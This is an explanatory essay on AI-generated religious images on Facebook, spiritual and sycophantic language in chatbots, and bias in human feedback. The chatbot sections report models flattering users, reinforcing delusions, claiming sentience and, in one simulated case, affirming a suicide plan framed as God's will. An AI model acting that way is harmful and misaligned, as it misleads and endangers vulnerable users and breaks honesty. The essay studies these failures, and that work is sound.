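DiResta and Goldstein found many of the pages by searching for captions. Pages that seemed unconnected often used the same phrases, such as "Made it with my own hands", so searching for a phrase turned up more pages. They also followed links between pages, checked pages that other users had complained about, and looked at what Facebook recommended to them. They identified AI images by eye, from mistakes such as a third hand and from long runs of pictures in the style of a popular generator.

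In April 2024 the pages had a median of 81,000 followers, and some had acquired them suspiciously. One page had belonged to a touring band with about 9,400 followers. In late December 2023 it became "Life Nature" and then gained more than 300,000 followers in a week.

Houses or cabins appeared on 43 of the pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. These numbers partly reflect which captions the researchers searched for, so they do not measure how common religious images were on Facebook as a whole.

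One picture showed Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, with the caption "Made it with my own hands!" It received 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments. A picture of a kitchen received far more interactions, 1.9 million, and its 40 million views made it one of the ten most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

Most comments did not mention whether a picture was real. Many people congratulated AI-generated children on their paintings, apparently believing the pictures were real, while a minority posted warnings. A blog post about the study, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook*, says that signs of this confusion appeared under pictures of mundane things, such as homes and children's art, and describes Shrimp Jesus as "(perhaps) obviously an artistic fantasy". An "Amen" under such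 a picture does not show that the commenter took it for a photograph, since a believer might say the same to a painting.

Many viewers did not follow these pages. Facebook's feed also recommends posts from sources a user has no connection to, and the share of feed views going to such posts grew from 8% in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. After DiResta and Goldstein clicked on AI images for their research, Facebook showed them more and more of these images, although they had not followed or liked any of the pages. They suspect that the feed promotes posts likely to get a reaction, but they inferred this from what they saw, not from the ranking software.

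### From likes to more of the same

Engagement selection starts with many variants, and anyone with a ready-made generator such as Midjourney can produce dozens of pictures in an afternoon. DiResta and Goldstein describe a page that posted a batch of pictures of children with wooden sculptures, then women with cakes, then children with cars made of rocks. Reactions arrive within hours, and the person running the page can make more of whatever did well. Other pages copy the successful pictures and captions.

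Facebook's feed then gives the most popular images an even larger audience. According to 404 Media's *Facebook's Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam*, hundreds of pages were posting dozens of times a day, and as increasingly outlandish pictures went viral, Facebook recommended them to people who had reacted to earlier ones.

People keep posting these images because they make money. Some pages put a link in the first comment to a website full of advertisements. Meta also pays creators directly. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) reports that it was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, who learned the trade from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram. In one Hindi video, the influencer Gyan Abhishek shows an AI image of a starving old man covered in insects. He says that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes and that this picture, with 700 likes, must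 have earned $100. At that rate it would have earned $70, so his figures are better read as a sales pitch than as a record of earnings. Such lessons let newcomers start with themes that have already worked for someone else.

A small advantage can grow quickly. Suppose Jesus appears in a tenth of the first batch of images a page posts, and those images get twice as many reactions each as the others. If the operator divides each new batch between the two kinds in proportion to the total reactions each kind received, Jesus will appear in 18% of the second batch, 31% of the third and 47% of the fourth. The same arithmetic applies to repeated rounds of training.

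There is no sign that anyone trained an image generator on the likes these images received. The generators' weights stayed the same, and someone else who typed the same prompts would have got the same kind of pictures. The software that ranks the feed probably learns from clicks, but it only chooses among existing posts. People did the rest of the selecting when they decided what to generate next.

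This process probably did not reveal the appeal of religion either. Business Insider's *Garbage AI posts like Shrimp Jesus are destroying Facebook* describes a page called "Thank Jesus For Everything", which promoted local musicians until hackers took it over in January 2023. The page then reposted the kind of religious images that had circulated on Facebook for years, such as prayers in Comic Sans over clip art, and only later posted AI pictures of Jesus. Whoever ran the page apparently knew that religious posts could attract an audience before using a generator to make them.

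### Reasons to think religion mattered

The most direct evidence is the number of "Amen" comments. Many Christians have learned to treat a request to answer "Amen" as a cue to show piety. The reply takes a second to type and counts as engagement. CathNews' *Facebook users say 'amen' to AI images of Jesus* (2024) describes streams of such comments under bizarre pictures, and lists Jesus built from plastic bottles or carved from sand among the most common images. Some of the comments appear sincere. AAP's *Crackers AI clickbait causing confusion online* quotes one left under a picture of a child with a Jesus made of potatoes: "Amen and congratulations young man".

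Insights' *Why are there so many AI images of Jesus on social media?* calls the "Amen" comment a "growth hack". When one person writes it, Facebook recommends the post to others, who write it too. The article adds that religious posts had become more visible because Facebook was giving less prominence to news. If so, the posts owed part of their success to reduced competition from news rather than to the images themselves.

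A Jesus with a body made of shrimps also resembles what cognitive scientists of religion call a minimally counterintuitive concept, though such strangeness seems to help people remember an idea more than it makes them like it.

Another popular type of picture combines religion with face perception. In Michigan Public's *AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media. Here's why* (2024), a Facebook user describes images with the caption "Close your eyes 70% and see magic", in which vegetables, a tractor and a little girl together form the face of Jesus. Squinting makes the face easier to see because it blurs the fine detail. The face is there by design, so this is not quite pareidolia. The user found it obvious without squinting, but people who need to squint may enjoy discovering it, as they could with any famous face.

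### Other explanations for the reactions

The pages also succeeded with many non-religious images. In the same video, Abhishek shows "Dream Home", a page with 113,000 followers that posts houses shaped like roosters, giraffes and mushrooms. He says that the more unusual a picture is, the more engagement it gets. Mushroom houses and shrimp Jesus are both strange, so novelty could explain much of their success.

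Pity and admiration also attract engagement without religion. DiResta and Goldstein found the caption "No one ever blessed me" on pictures of old people, amputees and infants. They also found that posts with the words "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks" collected more than a million interactions in about three months. According to 404 Media, some pages bought advertisements that featured Jesus, while others asked people to like the page "If you Respect US Army". Other images use sex appeal, such as those CathNews describes of flight attendants praying with Jesus or covered in mud.

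Even a plain portrait of Jesus may win reactions because the face is attractive, not only because viewers revere him. CNN (2024) noted that the AI versions are handsome and linked this to how artists have traditionally depicted him. The experiments on image ranking showed that people tend to favour pictures of attractive faces, so comparing reactions to Jesus with reactions to an average stranger would partly measure the effect of looks.

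A reaction also does not have to mean approval. The Stanford Internet Observatory's blog post suggests that people share Shrimp Jesus because they want their friends to be as baffled as they are. An angry or mocking reply can add to a post's comment count just as an "Amen" does. *Understanding the Use of Fauxtography on Social Media* (2020), an older study of misleading photographs, reports that such pictures raised engagement whether or not they were true, and that people often used them as memes. The claim that AI content exploits piety depends on why people react, even though the reason hardly matters to the person running a page.

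Finally, some of the reactions may not come from people. Insights quotes Rohan Salmond, who writes about faith and the internet, as suspecting that bots and hijacked accounts post the first "Amens" and that real believers then join in. He presents this as his own theory and offers no measurements. If he is right, the early reactions don't reflect human taste, but the later ones still depend on people who feel that "Amen" is the proper response.

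### Nearly 9,000 comments

The most detailed study of the comments is *The illusion of reality*, by Márk Miskolczi of Corvinus University of Budapest. In spring 2025, he observed 12 Facebook pages. He collected 146 pictures that both his own checklist and an online detector classified as AI-generated, along with 11,547 comments. He removed about a fifth of the comments as probably written by bots, and a few more as meaningless.

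The table shows the most common kinds among the remaining 8,922 comments, together with the sceptical ones.

| Kind of comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Birthday wishes | 22% |
| Encouragement | 20% |
| Religious phrases, such as "Amen" or "God bless" | 17% |
| Congratulations on someone's work | 12% |
| Doubt, criticism or irony | 6% |

Only 3% of the comments pointed out that a picture was fake or made by AI.

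Religious pictures made up 5% of the images, or about seven, and all of them showed the face of Jesus hidden in a landscape. If every picture had attracted the same number of comments, these would have received about 450, yet people left 1,490 religious comments. Most of the religious comments therefore probably appeared under other pictures. A typical one, addressed to an invented person, read "Happy Birthday with God's blessing!" People on these pages often seem to use religious language to be kind to a stranger, so a count of "Amens" is a poor measure of how well religious images perform.

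The result does not rule out a role for religion. Seven of the 12 pages had devotional names, such as "Jesus loves us" and "Catholic Prayer Group". Their followers may have been unusually devout. The page's name could also have served as the piety cue, if followers trusted a picture of an old couple more because a prayer group had posted it.

Miskolczi concludes that nostalgic village scenes, long marriages and forgotten birthdays were the most effective themes at suppressing doubt. Pictures about ethnic conflict, or about a child whose birthday everyone had ignored, met with less engagement or more scepticism. He puts religious images in neither group. *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook* (Dolan, 2026), an article based on an interview with him, instead lists the ignored child among the effective themes. Neither version deserves much weight, because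 the ignored child and ethnic conflict each made up about 1% of the images, which is one or two pictures, and Miskolczi does not report how many comments or likes each theme received.

No one has independently tested his method for removing bots either. He excluded any comment that showed at least two of ten warning signs, including repeating the same phrase and using identical language on different subjects. A devout person who writes "Amen" under everything could easily show both. The filter may therefore have removed some of the believers the study needed to count and missed more sophisticated bots.

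Miskolczi also inferred people's biases from their comments. PsyPost's *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* notes that this method cannot show how many commenters believed the pictures and how many were joking. He told Dolan that crude images still got strong reactions if the story was moving, and that many people seemed to comment to feel less alone. This suggests that the caption and the company of other commenters may matter more than the image itself.

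### Soldiers and crying children

By 2026, farms were using the same approach in video. Wilkins (2026), in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, describes an account called "America's Honor", which began posting in July and had more than 113,000 followers by early October. In one clip, an AI-generated American soldier at a remote outpost says "Wait, don't scroll", asks viewers to remember him if he never comes home, and tells those who still support veterans to press the follow button. Wilkins notes that cruder patriotic pictures were already circulating in 2024, and that later posts sexualised members of the armed forces.

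*Meta Won't Say If It Violates Its Policies to Upload AI-Generated Videos* (Wilkins, 2026), a second report from the same month, covers clips of police arresting children who are clutching a loaf of bread. In the clips, an officer tells the sobbing child that he will go free if the viewer follows and shares.

These videos work much like the "Amen" posts. They pair someone who deserves respect or pity with a request for a tiny gesture that a decent person might feel bad about refusing. If that someone can be a soldier, a hungry child or Jesus, much of the response may come from the request itself. Religion would then be one of several ways an operator can make viewers feel obliged, and the best choice would depend on the audience.

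Commercial pages have also turned to content that provokes anger. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hate for profit* (2026) describes a Sri Lanka-based network that made money from anti-migrant messages aimed at the United Kingdom. Religious content persists, however, and *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026) reports that AI-generated spiritual teachers now have audiences in the millions.

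Tubefilter (2026) reports that Facebook cracked down on unoriginal posts and that views of original short videos roughly doubled in the second half of 2025. But Facebook's rules do not specifically class AI-generated content as spam. Meta still pays some creators through an invitation-only programme, and Pisoni (2026), in *Meta Has Paid Far Right Accounts for Their Posts*, found that far-right accounts were among them. At least some creators therefore still have an incentive to produce whatever gets a reaction.

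### The pictures that failed

All of this evidence is incomplete because researchers and journalists notice the pictures that spread, and hardly anyone records the ones that don't. Suppose 20 pictures of Jesus and 10 pictures of houses go viral. If the pages posted 1,000 of each, a picture of Jesus was twice as likely to go viral as a picture of a house. If they posted 4,000 pictures of Jesus and 1,000 of houses, it was half as likely.

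Outsiders also cannot see how many people viewed most posts. Facebook publishes view counts only for the 20 most viewed posts of each quarter, which included the kitchen image. About one in 21 views of that image led to an interaction. Nobody outside the company can calculate the same rate for the crab Jesus, so its 209,000 reactions could mean that the picture was unusually appealing or that Facebook showed a mediocre picture to a very large audience.

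Meta could supply some of the missing data by releasing complete records for a sample of pages, including the failures, with the number of views for each post. These records would not separate the effect of a picture from the effect of the feed, which may show pictures of Jesus mostly to people who have liked similar ones before. Separating the two would require an experiment that shows different versions of the same picture to randomly chosen users.

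| | Ordinary body | Body made of shrimps |
|---|---|---|
| Jesus | Version A | Version B |
| Unfamiliar man, equally handsome | Version C | Version D |

If reverence drives the reactions, the pictures of Jesus should get more of them than the pictures of the other man, mainly among Christians. If novelty drives them, the pictures with shrimps should get more than those without, whatever the viewer's religion. If strangeness has a particular effect when the figure is sacred, adding shrimps should increase reactions to Jesus more than to the other man. The researchers could ask for an "Amen" on half the pictures and a "hello" on the other half, to measure the effect of the request. They would also need to exclude bots and ask some of the people who reacted whether they were moved, amused or appalled.

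The experiment would need a modest number of viewers by Facebook's standards. If 2% of viewers reacted to one version and 2.5% to another, about 14,000 viewers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To test whether selection then amplifies religious content, the researchers could start two groups of pages with the same mixed batch of pictures. They would choose each new batch according to the reactions in the first group and at random in the second. If pictures of Jesus became more common in the first group than in the second, selection would be responsible.

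## Spiritual and mystical language in deployed chatbots

Training can push a chatbot towards a style of language that nobody chose, whereas people on Facebook decide which religious pictures to make more of. Some deployed chatbots have produced a great deal of spiritual and mystical language. One agreed with a user who believed he had supernatural powers, and two copies of another model regularly drifted into talk of cosmic unity when left to talk to each other. Training on approval is one possible cause. There is good evidence that it helped make a deployed chatbot more flattering, but nobody has shown that it produced the mystical language.

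### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Four days later, the company began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The clicks probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

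An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal takes half a point off a flattering answer, while the clicks add a point. If the primary signal makes up 90% of the total score, flattery lowers an answer's score by 0.35 points. If it makes up 50%, flattery raises the score by 0.25 points. With β = 3, a kind of flattery found in 10% of the base model's answers would fall to about 4% in the first case and rise to 19% in the second, even though each signal scores flattery the same way in both cases.

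Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their clicks, choices and usage with everyone else's. The users seemed to like it. The automated test results also looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

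The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. The clicks also came too early to reflect any later harm. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The incident is strong evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about the effect of the clicks alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version trained without the clicks. Neither statement mentions religious or mystical language. Users who liked agreement may also have rewarded agreement with their spiritual beliefs, but there are no figures on this.

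### Nineteen people's conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studies the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o.

The team wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot has feelings. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how well each code fitted every message. Members of the team then labelled a sample of 560 messages, and the model's labels matched their majority verdict 78% of the time. The table shows the codes closest to spiritual language. The last column shows how many of the model's flags the human majority confirmed in a small sample for each code.

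| Content of the message | Average share of messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot brings up awakening, emergence or consciousness | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User brings up metaphysical themes | 19.3% | 8 of 13 |

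The figures for the chatbots' metaphysical themes and claims of sentience are the most reliable. The true rate of grand significance could be much lower than 37.5%, and even the human checkers often disagreed about it.

The code for metaphysical themes includes science fiction, so a message about a computer waking up would count even if it had no spiritual content. The team's short summaries of the 19 cases give a better idea of how often religion came up, and about a third of them mention gods, prophets, prophecy or something sacred. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Another came to see the chatbot as all-knowing and divine.

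Users sometimes introduced the religious theme themselves. One wrote stories about the origin of the universe, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and eventually identified it as a being from the texts they had written together. Another user came for career advice but ended up talking mostly about spiritual life and romance, and began to plan a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages as it was on average across all the logs. After a user treated it as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely. These ratios do not show that a particular user message triggered the chatbot's claim, because people who had romantic conversations may have received more claims of sentience throughout.

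After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer than after other messages at a similar point. Such claims may keep people talking, or they may be more common in conversations that would have been long anyway. The difference matters because OpenAI's A/B tests measure usage, among other things. If claims of sentience do keep people talking, a company that chose between models by usage would tend to choose the one that claimed sentience more often. Moore and colleagues have no evidence that any company did this.

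The sample cannot be used to estimate how common these conversations are. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred others. The team also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so delusions were guaranteed to appear in all 19. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, whose chatbots may also bring up consciousness occasionally.

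The withdrawn GPT-4o update can explain little of this. It was available for less than a week, while the 11 participants with dated messages had used chatbots over periods of 11 months to almost three years.

### The same user with different models

Researchers cannot tell from chat logs what the user contributed and what the model did. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to play the user. The study tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection that other software uses to reach a model. In each of these four setups, the simulated user held 14 conversations of 20 turns, each starting from a different opening message. The same 14 messages were used in every setup, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and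 reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help.

On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. The tests took place months after OpenAI withdrew the April update, so restoring the earlier version had not removed the problem. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. Both models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation and GPT-5 did so more as it went on.

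GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Kirgis and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed. The website may add instructions or filters that the API lacks, so training alone may not explain how a chatbot behaves there.

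The study is small, and the graders agreed only moderately. Its opening messages involve conspiracy theories, mania and pseudoscience, with no separate religious category. The team also used temporary chats, which switch off the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI has found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, so replies in ordinary chats may be worse than those in the study.

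### Simulated users with a divine mission

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) treats spiritual delusions as a separate category. The team had a language model recombine features of 40 published cases of delusions that chatbots had reinforced into 30 invented people. Some believed they were in an exclusive relationship with the AI, and others that the AI was sentient or godlike. A third group, which the team calls "spiritual messianic", believed they had a divine mission or were meant to reveal a hidden truth.

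Another language model played these people in 16-turn conversations. The user began casually, became more distressed, and in the last four turns spoke of self-harm, suicide or harming others. In a matching set of conversations, the same people had the same distress but no delusion. The team generated 4,200 conversations in total, using six models.

An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how far it confirmed the delusion and recorded whether it encouraged the user to seek professional or social support. The last column of the table covers only the final four turns.

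| Model | Exclusive relationship | Sentient AI | Spiritual mission | Replies suggesting support, spiritual mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.24 | 47% |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.36 | 3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.07 | 0.77 | 1.45 | 5% |

The four open-weight models confirmed spiritual delusions more than the other two kinds of delusion. In one conversation, an invented user described a suicide plan as obedience to God, and OLMo answered that God was with them. When the same user described similar thoughts without the religious explanation, OLMo suggested talking to a friend, a counsellor or another professional.

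When instructed to assess the distress before replying, the models nearly always rated it as serious in the last four turns, with or without a delusion. But the longer a model had gone along with the delusion, the less likely it was to intervene. The models may have done worst on the spiritual theme because they learn to treat people's faith with respect and then extend this respect to a dangerous plan, though Aquilina and colleagues did not test this. Each theme also had its own invented people, so some of the difference between themes may come from those people's stories.

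The team suspects that two models did much better because of differences in training, but it did not compare any model before and after a stage of training. OpenAI and Anthropic also use human feedback, so training on approval doesn't make this failure inevitable.

### Chatbots as oracles

Some people who are not in crisis also talk about AI in religious terms. Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, call this "GPTheology". They collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums on subjects such as futurism, AI, philosophy and Christianity. A language model extracted 7,857 short statements with a religious or spiritual meaning and grouped similar ones.

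In these statements, AI appears as an oracle, a god, or a saviour that will let people escape death by uploading their minds. Some users called simulated conversations with dead relatives a blessing. Others saw AI as demonic, and a popular thread on the Christianity forum suggested that merging brains with AI could produce the Antichrist. A chatbot that spoke like a god might therefore impress some users and horrify others, many of them devout.

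The posts do not show how common such views are, because the team found them by searching for phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI". Other search phrases, such as "I ask AI for life advice", have nothing to do with religion. Cheres and colleagues liken regular chatbot use to ritual and prompts to prayers, but users may not see them that way. Some posts are plainly jokes, such as one from a user who said they were always polite to the AI so that it would spare them when the revolution came.

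Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that could lie behind the claim that a chatbot is conscious. A company might hint that its chatbot is conscious to attract customers, a survey participant might give the answer they think is expected, and a member of a fan forum might want to show loyalty. Some users imagine for fun that a chatbot is conscious, as people do with cartoon characters, while others believe it or are even deluded about it. Peters cites surveys in which most participants attributed consciousness to ChatGPT, but these relied on self-reports, which cannot fully separate these attitudes.

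People attributed minds to chatbots long before anyone trained them on human approval. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, which produced replies by simple pattern-matching. Users readily believed that it understood them, which he later called "powerful delusional thinking". The mistake is understandable because, until recently, almost anything that could hold a conversation was a person, so fluent language was excellent evidence of a mind. The rustle in theories of agency detection, by contrast, is ambiguous evidence of an agent.

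Companies add to the effect when they design chatbots to say "I" and to express interest or concern. Training on user ratings could strengthen it further if users rate replies higher when they sound conscious or wise, but none of these studies measured whether users do.

### Two copies of Claude

The best-known spiritual behaviour in a chatbot appeared in conversations without a human user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' safety and behaviour, describes experiments in which researchers had two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other. The prompts were minimal, such as "You have complete freedom".

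In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their language became more spiritual and poetic. By the 30th turn, most conversations (Anthropic gives no exact figure) had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or messages that were blank except for a note of silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to move towards from many starting points.

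Across 200 of these conversations, "consciousness" appeared in every one, an average of 96 times, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The folded-hands emoji appeared in 42.5% of them and the om symbol in 32%. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The copies almost never mentioned supernatural beings and borrowed mostly from Buddhism and other Eastern traditions, so their language has little in common with the pictures of Jesus on Facebook.

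The pattern also appeared when Claude had a specific task. In Anthropic's tests, automated auditors tried to provoke bad behaviour, and about 13% of these interactions reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. One began with Claude planning a criminal network and ended with fragments of Zen Buddhism.

When the researchers let the two copies end the conversation at any time, the copies usually did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

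### A small leaning that grows

In the interview *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish discuss what happens when two copies of Claude talk to each other. Bowman says that whatever the copies discuss, they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the conversation and then drift into bliss. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests that fine-tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, gives Claude a slight leaning towards warm, curious and open-hearted conversation. In his account, each copy's warmth makes the other a little warmer, and after 50 rounds the result is extreme. Bowman thinks this explanation is about right.

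Suppose each turn has a 0.1% chance of tipping a conversation into a spiritual tone, and it never tips back. By turn 30, 3% of conversations would be spiritual. If the chance per turn were 2%, the share would be 45%. In the earlier example of a rare feature, a bonus of one point at β = 3 was enough to raise its frequency from 0.1% to 2%. Training could therefore have an effect that hardly anyone would notice in single replies but that changes many long conversations.

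Under the same assumptions, the chance of an audit becoming spiritual was about 0.3% per turn, since 13% did so within 50 turns. For more than half of the open conversations to become spiritual within 30 turns, the chance would have to be at least 2.3% per turn. The presence of a second copy of Claude, or the lack of a task, seems to make a large difference, because a person with a question keeps bringing the conversation back to it.

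The early endings also suggest that part of the pattern arises because the copies have no way to stop. After two copies have finished and thanked each other, they must still produce more messages, and increasingly lofty farewells may be the easiest way to continue. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it does not account for the audits, where Claude usually had something else to do.

Compounding also doesn't easily explain the order of events. Kyle Fish describes distinct phases, from coherent discussion to wilder speculation, then manic joy, and finally calm and near silence. If each copy only exaggerated the other's last message, talk about consciousness should lead to ever deeper talk about consciousness. Fish is also surprised that the copies nearly always go to this extreme rather than another. Something other than the feedback loop must create the tendency that the loop amplifies.

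### Where the leaning could come from

Human raters are one possible source of this language. Anthropic lists human feedback among its training methods, and raters may have preferred warm replies. They are less likely to have often rewarded transcendent ones, because most people ask chatbots about practical matters, so raters would seldom have seen such replies. If raters everywhere liked this style, other companies' chatbots should also show the pattern. The interviewer, Jake Eaton, says he really only sees it in Claude, but this is only his impression.

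The spiritual language could also come from the training text, which contains plenty of mysticism and plenty of fiction in which machines wonder whether they are conscious. Cheres and colleagues describe a project that asked several chatbots to invent a religion. The resulting religions had names such as "Luminara" and centred on inner light, truth and cosmic unity, so this vocabulary is not unique to Claude. But the training text also contains prophecies of doom, and Bowman got almost none when he wrote prompts to produce the dark, prophetic conversations he had seen people post from other experiments with Claude. The training text can explain where the vocabulary comes from, but not why Claude's language was so consistently blissful.

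Character training is a more specific possible cause. Anthropic trained Opus 4 to have selected character traits and used Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles and AI feedback. A curious, warm model with only another AI to be curious about could easily start talking about consciousness and then express gratitude. Anthropic states that the spiritual behaviour emerged without intentional training, but it could still be a side effect of training for something else. Bowman and Fish say that other Claude models show the pattern to varying degrees. These models differ in their training text, fine-tuning and much else, so comparing them cannot identify the cause.

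Some readers take the pattern as a sign that Claude prefers such conversations, but the evidence is mixed. When the researchers showed Opus 4 the transcripts, it described them as positive and said the interactions should continue, but it usually ended such conversations early when it could. In a separate experiment where it chose between pairs of tasks, it strongly avoided harmful ones but had no consistent preference for any topic. Anthropic is not confident that the model's reports and choices reveal anything about its welfare. A preference would also not replace the other explanations, because it too would have to come from the model's training.

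These explanations are compatible. The vocabulary could come from training text, the warmth from character training or raters, and the extreme result from repetition. No person was reading or rating the messages as the copies wrote them, so the behaviour was not winning anyone's approval at the time. At most, it was a by-product of earlier approval of something milder.

### Comparing stages of training

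These observations don't show that approval training causes spiritual language, because none compares versions of a model that differ only in that training. The most direct test would run the same two-copy conversations with one model at each stage: the base model, and the model after it has learned from example answers, after character training, and after RLHF. A base model continues text instead of answering, so the researchers would have to give it the opening turns of a dialogue. With 200 conversations per stage, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 14-percentage-point difference between two stages.

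Anthropic already has some of the material, because it saved versions of Opus 4 from various points in training and tested them for dangerous capabilities. These included "helpful-only" versions, which lacked the usual training against harmful answers.

If spiritual language became much more common after RLHF, raters' approval would be a likely cause, but RLHF might only have strengthened a trait from an earlier stage of training. To distinguish these explanations, the developers would need to continue training one saved version of the model twice, once with the reward from human choices and once without it. They could also give the reward model sets of equally helpful replies in plain, warm and spiritual styles. If the warm replies scored higher but the spiritual ones gained nothing extra, that would suggest that raters' preferences led to the warmth and that the mysticism came from somewhere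 else.

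## What can be done about bias in human feedback

If raters did reward Claude for warmth, that may not have been a mistake, because many people value warmth. Developers who want to remove bias from human feedback first have to decide which preferences are biases. People's choices alone don't show this, so every remedy assumes something about what people want. The most precise remedies target biases that someone has already identified, and most remedies work better for questions with a right answer than for matters of awe or piety.

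### Biases and values

Under one test, called reflective endorsement, a preference is a bias if the person would reject it after thinking it over with all the relevant facts. The people who approved of the robot hand, for example, would presumably have changed their minds after seeing it from the side. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), similarly aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of an AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect.

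A believer who loves a picture of a saint may well endorse that love on reflection, even if it comes from upbringing. People also learn from their parents to love music or value honesty, and few give these up when they discover why they have them. This weakens a sceptic's objection that the love would fade if the believer examined its origins. The believer may also think the saint is real and deserves reverence, which would make the response correct. Because the believer and the sceptic start from different beliefs about the world, careful reflection can lead them to opposite conclusions.

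Developers can often avoid this dispute by asking whether raters would, on reflection, consider a feature relevant to the question they are answering. Believers and sceptics can agree that a halo does not make a hand better drawn. But if raters are asked which picture they would hang on the wall, the halo is relevant, and preferring the picture that has one is not a mistake. Believers may object more strongly than sceptics to a Facebook page that uses the face of Christ to collect "Amens".

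The judgments people reach on reflection are not always stable, however. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) cites research in which people's judgments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. What people endorse on reflection therefore depends partly on who guides them.

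### What choices cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a computer could work out what people want by watching what they do. They model a person as a reward function, $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's errors. If someone always picks a picture of a saint over a plain portrait, the choices fit two explanations equally well. The person may want the picture of the saint more, or their planner may be biased toward it.

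| What the person prefers | How the person chooses | What the person picks |
|---|---|---|
| The saint | Takes the picture they like more | The saint |
| The plain portrait | Takes the picture they like less | The saint |

The second explanation is absurd, but no further choices could rule it out. Reversing both the wants and the way of choosing always leaves the behaviour unchanged:

$$p(R) = (-p)(-R)$$

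Here $-R$ reverses everything the person wants, and $-p$ is a planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. Ferrara and colleagues' proof about votes has a similar conclusion, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

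Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not help here. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it needs only two extra minus signs. Another very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed list of responses.

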